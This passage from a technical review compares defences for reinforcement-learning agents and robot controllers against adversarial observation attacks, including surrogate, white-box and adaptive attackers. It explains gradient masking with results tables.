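| None, white-box attack | 19.8 | −20.3 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| None, attack through a substitute | 19.8 | 18.4 | −10.3 | −18.3 |
| Adversarial training | 17.9 | 16.1 | −4.7 | −10.2 |
| SA regulariser | 18.9 | 17.4 | −1.4 | −8.2 |
| POTBSG | 18.0 | 16.6 | −6.2 | −9.7 |
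| Median filter | 18.2 | 17.7 | 9.4 | 3.0 |
| MimicDiffusion | 19.5 | 18.7 | 13.6 | 5.4 |

He and colleagues also applied the training defences to A3C, TRPO and PPO agents. The defences reduced the damage, but all 12 combinations still lost on average under AAT, with scores between −1.5 and −12.1.

The fast gradient results are harder to interpret because He and colleagues do not say whether the attacks on defended agents used the agents' own gradients. If the attacks used a substitute's gradients, the high scores are little evidence that the defences work, since that attack barely harmed even the undefended agent.

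Both cleaning methods kept the agent's average score above zero, and the simple median filter did better than all three training defences. But He and colleagues do not describe retraining AAT on filtered frames, and an attacker who knew about the filter might do more damage.

### Attacks on hardened robot controllers

Fan and colleagues tested attacks through a surrogate more directly. They attacked six hardened versions of their controllers and trained a new set of attack models for each. Three had been trained against attacks or uniform noise, and the other three with forms of the SA regulariser, labelled kl, klmc and klmr. The table gives the average number of safety violations per episode with an l-infinity budget of 0.10.

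| Controller | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Trained against reward-raising attacks | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Trained against violation-raising attacks | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Trained on uniform noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Regularised, kl | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Regularised, klmc | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Regularised, klmr | 31.3 | 13.8 | excluded |

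Regularisation helped in every task, while adversarial and noise training gave uneven protection. On DroneRun, controllers trained either way had more violations than the undefended one. That comparison may exaggerate the harm from this training, because the attack on the undefended drone was unusually weak and did less damage than random noise.

Testing with random noise alone would have made adversarial and noise training look more effective than they were. On CarCircle, random noise caused about 48 violations in the undefended controller and between 0.1 and 15 in those trained with either defence. The surrogate attack still caused at least 65 in each of these defended controllers.

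On DroneRun, regularisation lowered the attack-free return from 1,137 to 553, and the researchers excluded the klmr controller because its return was near zero. A controller may avoid violations simply by never taking off, so a low violation count alone doesn't show that it is useful.

Driving more slowly worked well as a defence in CarRun, because a car well below the speed limit can make a larger mistake without exceeding it. Controllers trained with a different safety algorithm, FOCOPS, drove more slowly and earned 7 to 15 per cent less reward. They had no violations at perturbation budgets up to 0.10. At 0.20, they had 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the usual controller.

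### Why hiding gradients does not stop a surrogate

Some defences make the target's gradients hard to use without making its actions harder to change. If a defender multiplies a DQN agent's Q-values by 1,000, those in the Pong example become 700, 100 and −500. These values are so far apart that the softmax gradient vanishes and a simple white-box attack fails.

The defence does not change which action has the largest Q-value for any observation, so the agent behaves exactly as before. An eavesdropper records the same log, trains the same imitation model and computes the same perturbations, which work as well as they did without the defence.

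Defensive distillation is meant to smooth a network's decisions by training a second network on the first one's output probabilities. Schott and colleagues note, however, that the resulting models remain vulnerable to black-box attacks and effective gradient attacks.

A surrogate attack can therefore help reveal a defence that only hides gradients. If it does more damage than a white-box attack with the same aim, the target's gradients are probably misleading. Fan and colleagues' klmc controller showed no such sign on CarCircle. It had 0.8 violations per episode under a surrogate attack and 7.5 under an attack that used the controller's own gradients, both far below the undefended controller's 96.8.

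### Testing against attackers who know the defence

A defence may work only because the attacker was unprepared for it. Fan and colleagues partly avoided this problem by refitting the attacker's models to each hardened controller, and the models fitted about as well as before. An attacker facing a median filter could apply the same filter to the surrogate's input, so that the gradient accounts for it. If the controller randomises its actions, the attacker could record for longer and average out the randomness.

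An informed attacker can also choose changes the defence was not designed for. Sun and colleagues' Freeway agent, for example, removed noise from its frames but changed its action much more often when the attacker rotated the picture slightly.
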